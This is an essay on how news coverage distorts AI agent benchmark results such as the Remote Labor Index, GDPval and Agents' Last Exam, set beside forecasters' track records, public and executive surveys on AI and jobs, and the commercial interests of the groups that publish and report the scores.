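Coverage of the Remote Labor Index emphasized failure. The United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* reports that agents "fail at 97%" of real remote work tasks. The figure is right, since the best agent completed 2.5% of projects, but it leaves out how much of the failed work was usable. Futurism's *We Have WFH at Home* presents the completion rate as a share of the work itself, reporting that no agent could "perform more than 3 percent of the work", although an agent can do much of the work on a project and still fail it.

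UNU also calls the 2.5% the success rate for "the easy stuff", because the index excludes harder work such as customer service. But it also excludes most writing, which its designers thought AI could already do too well.

GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the Remote Labor Index projects and won or tied on about 39% of the GDPval tasks, so a sudden change in AI can't explain why the headlines differ.

In July 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reported a best full-pass rate of 26.2% on Agents' Last Exam, slightly above the 24.0% discussed earlier. PYMNTS told readers that the test gave no partial credit, but the benchmark's paper also includes partial-credit scores, and the best agent's mean score across the three tiers was about 42%. A headline with that number would have been just as accurate and sounded much more impressive.

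PYMNTS also presented the result as a test of predictions that agents would replace most knowledge workers within a year or two. A score from mid-2026 can show that this hadn't happened yet, but not whether it would happen by the end of 2027.

Fortune's *MIT created duplicate AI workers to tackle thousands of different tasks* (2026) mistook a minimum standard for the typical result. According to the headline, AI is "just 'minimally sufficient'" most of the time. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, 60% of outputs were at least minimally sufficient, but that includes the 49.7% that also reached the quality of an average worker. Only about 10% met the minimum without reaching that level.

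### When a low score reads as "cannot"

Even people who work on a test can wrongly take a low score as a sign that progress will be slow. In June 2026, when the best published score on the Remote Labor Index was 4.17%, Udari Madhushani Sehwag, a Scale AI researcher who co-wrote the index's paper, told Human Resources Director, "I wouldn't expect to see a rapid jump" (*Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*, 2026). The best score rose to 15.8% the next month and 41.3% by November.

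Part of the apparent plateau came from a gap in testing. The 4.17% score dated from February. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, but its score of 6.3% didn't appear until July.

Small percentages also make growth easy to miss. The score rose by two thirds in about four months, from 2.5% to 4.17%, yet Human Resources Director wrote that it had "barely moved" since the launch. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) admits he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. A forecast that assumed continued growth of two thirds every four months would have put the automation rate at about 8% in July and 13% in November. This would have been better than Sehwag's forecast, but still much too low.

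Some of the July increase came from more generous test conditions, which Sehwag's forecast may not have allowed for. Her practical advice was more cautious than her forecast. She recommended that people use agents as assistants, which might cut a 30-minute task to 10 minutes, and review the output.

Sehwag also urged companies to base decisions on existing evidence instead of projections. That advice works for a software subscription they can cancel next month, but less well for deciding whom to train, because the training has to remain useful for years.

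### Old scores and altered retellings

A day after the interview appeared, *AI Agent表現不如預期 新研究揭不到5%任務能獨力完成* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, presented the almost eight-month-old index as new research. It repeated Sehwag's forecast and reported that poor-quality output was not the reason for the low score. Human Resources Director had written that poor quality was not *simply* the reason, and Mazeika and colleagues had found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables.

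The press also kept citing the original 2.5% score. The Washington Post (2026) built a January feature around it, though the feature also mentioned a newer result, in which Gemini 3 Pro completed 1.3% of projects, up from 0.8% for Google's previous model. It quoted Jason Hausenloy, one of the index's researchers, as saying, "The trend lines are there." Slashdot readers discussed the feature under the headline *AI Fails at Most Remote Work, Researchers Find*, which didn't mention the improvement.

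UNU's page is undated and still refers to "today's" agents. A reader in December 2026 will see a 97% failure rate when the current rate is about 59%. UNU suggests citing the study to anyone who predicts that AI will replace all remote workers within five years, but Mazeika himself warned in Tech Brew's *AI agents still majorly struggle with real-world work* that things could look very different in five years.

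Publishing each score with its date and an earlier score for comparison would prevent much of this confusion. 9am.works (2026) does this for the leaderboard score of 15.8% it found on September 7, which it describes as six times the original score but still a failure on five of every six jobs.

### When a high score reads as "nearly replaced"

The opposite mistake is to treat a high score as the share of a job that AI can take over. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reported that Claude matched or outpaced people on tasks that make up much of the work of grants managers, software developers and editors. But the published GDPval results cover too few tasks per occupation to represent a whole job. The article does note that the test leaves out meetings, client relationships and work with incomplete instructions.

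Price comparisons can mislead in the same way. The Washington Post contrasts a web game a person made for $1,485 with one Claude Sonnet made for less than $30. Even the best AI version lacked the brewing theme the client had requested, so the client would have had to pay for fixes or accept the wrong game.

Hong and colleagues' subtitle makes clear that their score measures rubric completion, saying that top models complete "about two-thirds of our rubric". If a news report shortened that to "AI does two thirds of real work", readers would not learn that every output fell short of the standard for employees. People who use the tools can misjudge them too. Developers in METR's first trial wrongly thought AI was speeding them up.

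By November 2026, even the Remote Labor Index had prompted alarming headlines. Two days after Anthropic announced the 41.3% score, Hinchcliffe (2026) wrote in *The Looming Labor Cliff* that AI was completing "entire remote-work projects unassisted". This was true of about two in five projects in the test, and a client would still have to find out which projects AI had completed successfully.

### What forecasters expected

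Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a major open math problem | About 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
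| FrontierMath, a test of very hard math problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| US work assisted by AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
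| Large effects on GDP and employment | Not yet (most forecasters) | Not yet |

Forecasters made their largest errors on mathematics, but most were right about jobs. Someone who raised their forecast of job losses in 2025 because test scores were beating expectations would have made it less accurate, at least so far.

Todd chose which forecasts to include, and he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level general AI by 2030, so he has some stake in the result. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives a more favorable picture of forecasters' accuracy. In the survey it reviews, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median forecast was 12.6 points too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills.

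Reporters often contrast cautious experts with optimistic executives, as in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. By Todd's count, the executives predicted the pace of progress more accurately, although the experts sound more trustworthy because they have less to gain from promoting AI. Experts have since moved toward the executives' view. Both experts and superforecasters surveyed in April and May expected AI to have a greater impact on society than they had nine months earlier (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, 2026).

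The same panel has forecast the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* gives the experts' predictions as 4% in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030. These figures measure adoption. An hour counts as assisted whether AI did most of the work or corrected one sentence, so an 18% share could occur alongside many job losses or none.

### Surveys of the public, executives and workers

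Many people expect AI to reduce employment, but the typical person expects a modest fall. In a 2025 survey by Bentley University and Gallup that the Post cites, about three quarters of Americans thought AI would reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade. For *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), Korinek, Jones and colleagues asked US adults more detailed questions and put the answers into an economic model. The median respondent's answers implied that employment in cognitive work would fall by 4% by 2030 while GDP rose by 8%. The two results are compatible because the first survey counts everyone who expects a fall, however small.

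Executives seem to expect more reorganization than one would predict from the early automation rates. An article in Human Resources Director cites a Salesforce survey of 200 heads of human resources, of whom 89% believed agents would help them move employees into new roles. They expected to redeploy about 23% of their workforce. This expectation and a completion rate below 5% could both be right, although the article treats them as inconsistent. If agents save employees enough time, a company can reassign some of them even if the agents never finish a project alone. Salesforce sells AI agents, so it has a reason to publicize a survey that makes them look useful.

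The World Economic Forum's latest jobs report projects 89 million net new jobs worldwide by 2032, only 400,000 of them due to AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Jobs & economy*. The AI figure is also net, so AI could eliminate millions of jobs and create slightly more.

Workers may be more worried about pay than about losing their jobs. *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes surveys of workers' resistance to AI. As a possible explanation, Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo suggests that AI is holding down wages without reducing the number of jobs.

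### Whether the wording of a score changes beliefs

These surveys don't show that test scores caused people's expectations, because people also hear about layoffs, use chatbots and listen to company leaders. There seems to be no published experiment in which participants saw the same test result in different forms and then answered questions about jobs, so the effect of the measure on people's beliefs is inferred from the coverage.

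The closest experiment is *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), which surveyed employers in the German tax advisory industry about how much of four occupations' work machines could do. A random selection of them then saw expert estimates for tax clerks and tax assistants, for tax advisors and auditors, or for all four. A control group saw only their own answers. The estimates raised employers' beliefs about what machines could do but did not change their short-run hiring plans. These were estimates of technical feasibility, not test scores, which might have a different effect.

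In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants said, before and after reading about AI, whether they thought it would replace human experts or help them work more efficiently. These questions are closer to the ones in the headlines, but the experiment was about humanlike descriptions of AI, not scores.

A cheap survey could directly test how the choice of score affects public expectations. On the Near-Term tier of Agents' Last Exam, for example, Codex failed 62% of tasks, fully passed 38% and had a mean score of 65%. Researchers could show each figure to a different group and ask how many jobs they expect AI to replace in five years. A fourth group could see both the full-pass rate and the mean score, to test whether reporting them together corrects the misunderstanding or confuses people.

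### Who publishes the scores

AI developers benefit when their models look capable. But OpenAI published GDPval results in which a competitor's model came first, which makes the test harder to dismiss as advertising. Developers also have reason to reassure people about jobs. OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, told Axios that the economic value comes from AI "as a complement to workers". Transformer objects that new employees learn by doing routine tasks, so a company that hands those tasks to AI may stop hiring beginners.

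Anthropic's messages have been less consistent. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within a few years. Tech Brew left out "entry-level" when it reported this. In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he did not see a significant effect on the US labor market. Lichtenberg (2026) covered this under the headline *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, but the absence of an effect in July 2026 doesn't disprove a warning about the following years. McCrory also co-wrote the survey by Korinek and colleagues, which Anthropic's institute published.

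Companies that sell training data, by contrast, can gain when models fail a test, because developers then have a reason to buy data that would help them pass. Scale AI introduced the Remote Labor Index with the question "Can AI actually automate jobs?" About a week later, in early November 2025, its *Company Updates & Technology Articles* promoted agents it had trained for insurance and legal work and reported that they outperformed leading models. Mercor, Snorkel AI and Surge AI also support or run tests while selling data or expert labor to AI developers. This commercial interest is more likely to affect which tasks the companies choose than how they grade them. Scale AI's evaluators also did the grading for the much higher July scores.

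The Center for AI Safety wants policymakers to prepare for automation, so it has a reason to emphasize rapid progress. But in 2025 its director, Dan Hendrycks, said he hoped the very low first scores would give people "more accurate impressions" of AI. When the center announced the jump to 15.8%, it also acknowledged that a client would have rejected all three Fable 5 deliverables it chose as examples.

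People who report or interpret the scores can have commercial interests too. In its January feature, The Washington Post disclosed a content partnership with OpenAI. The 9am.works post, which advises freelancers to sell "supervised delivery", cites an Upwork finding that adding a human expert raised agents' completion rates by up to 70%. Upwork makes money when clients hire those experts.
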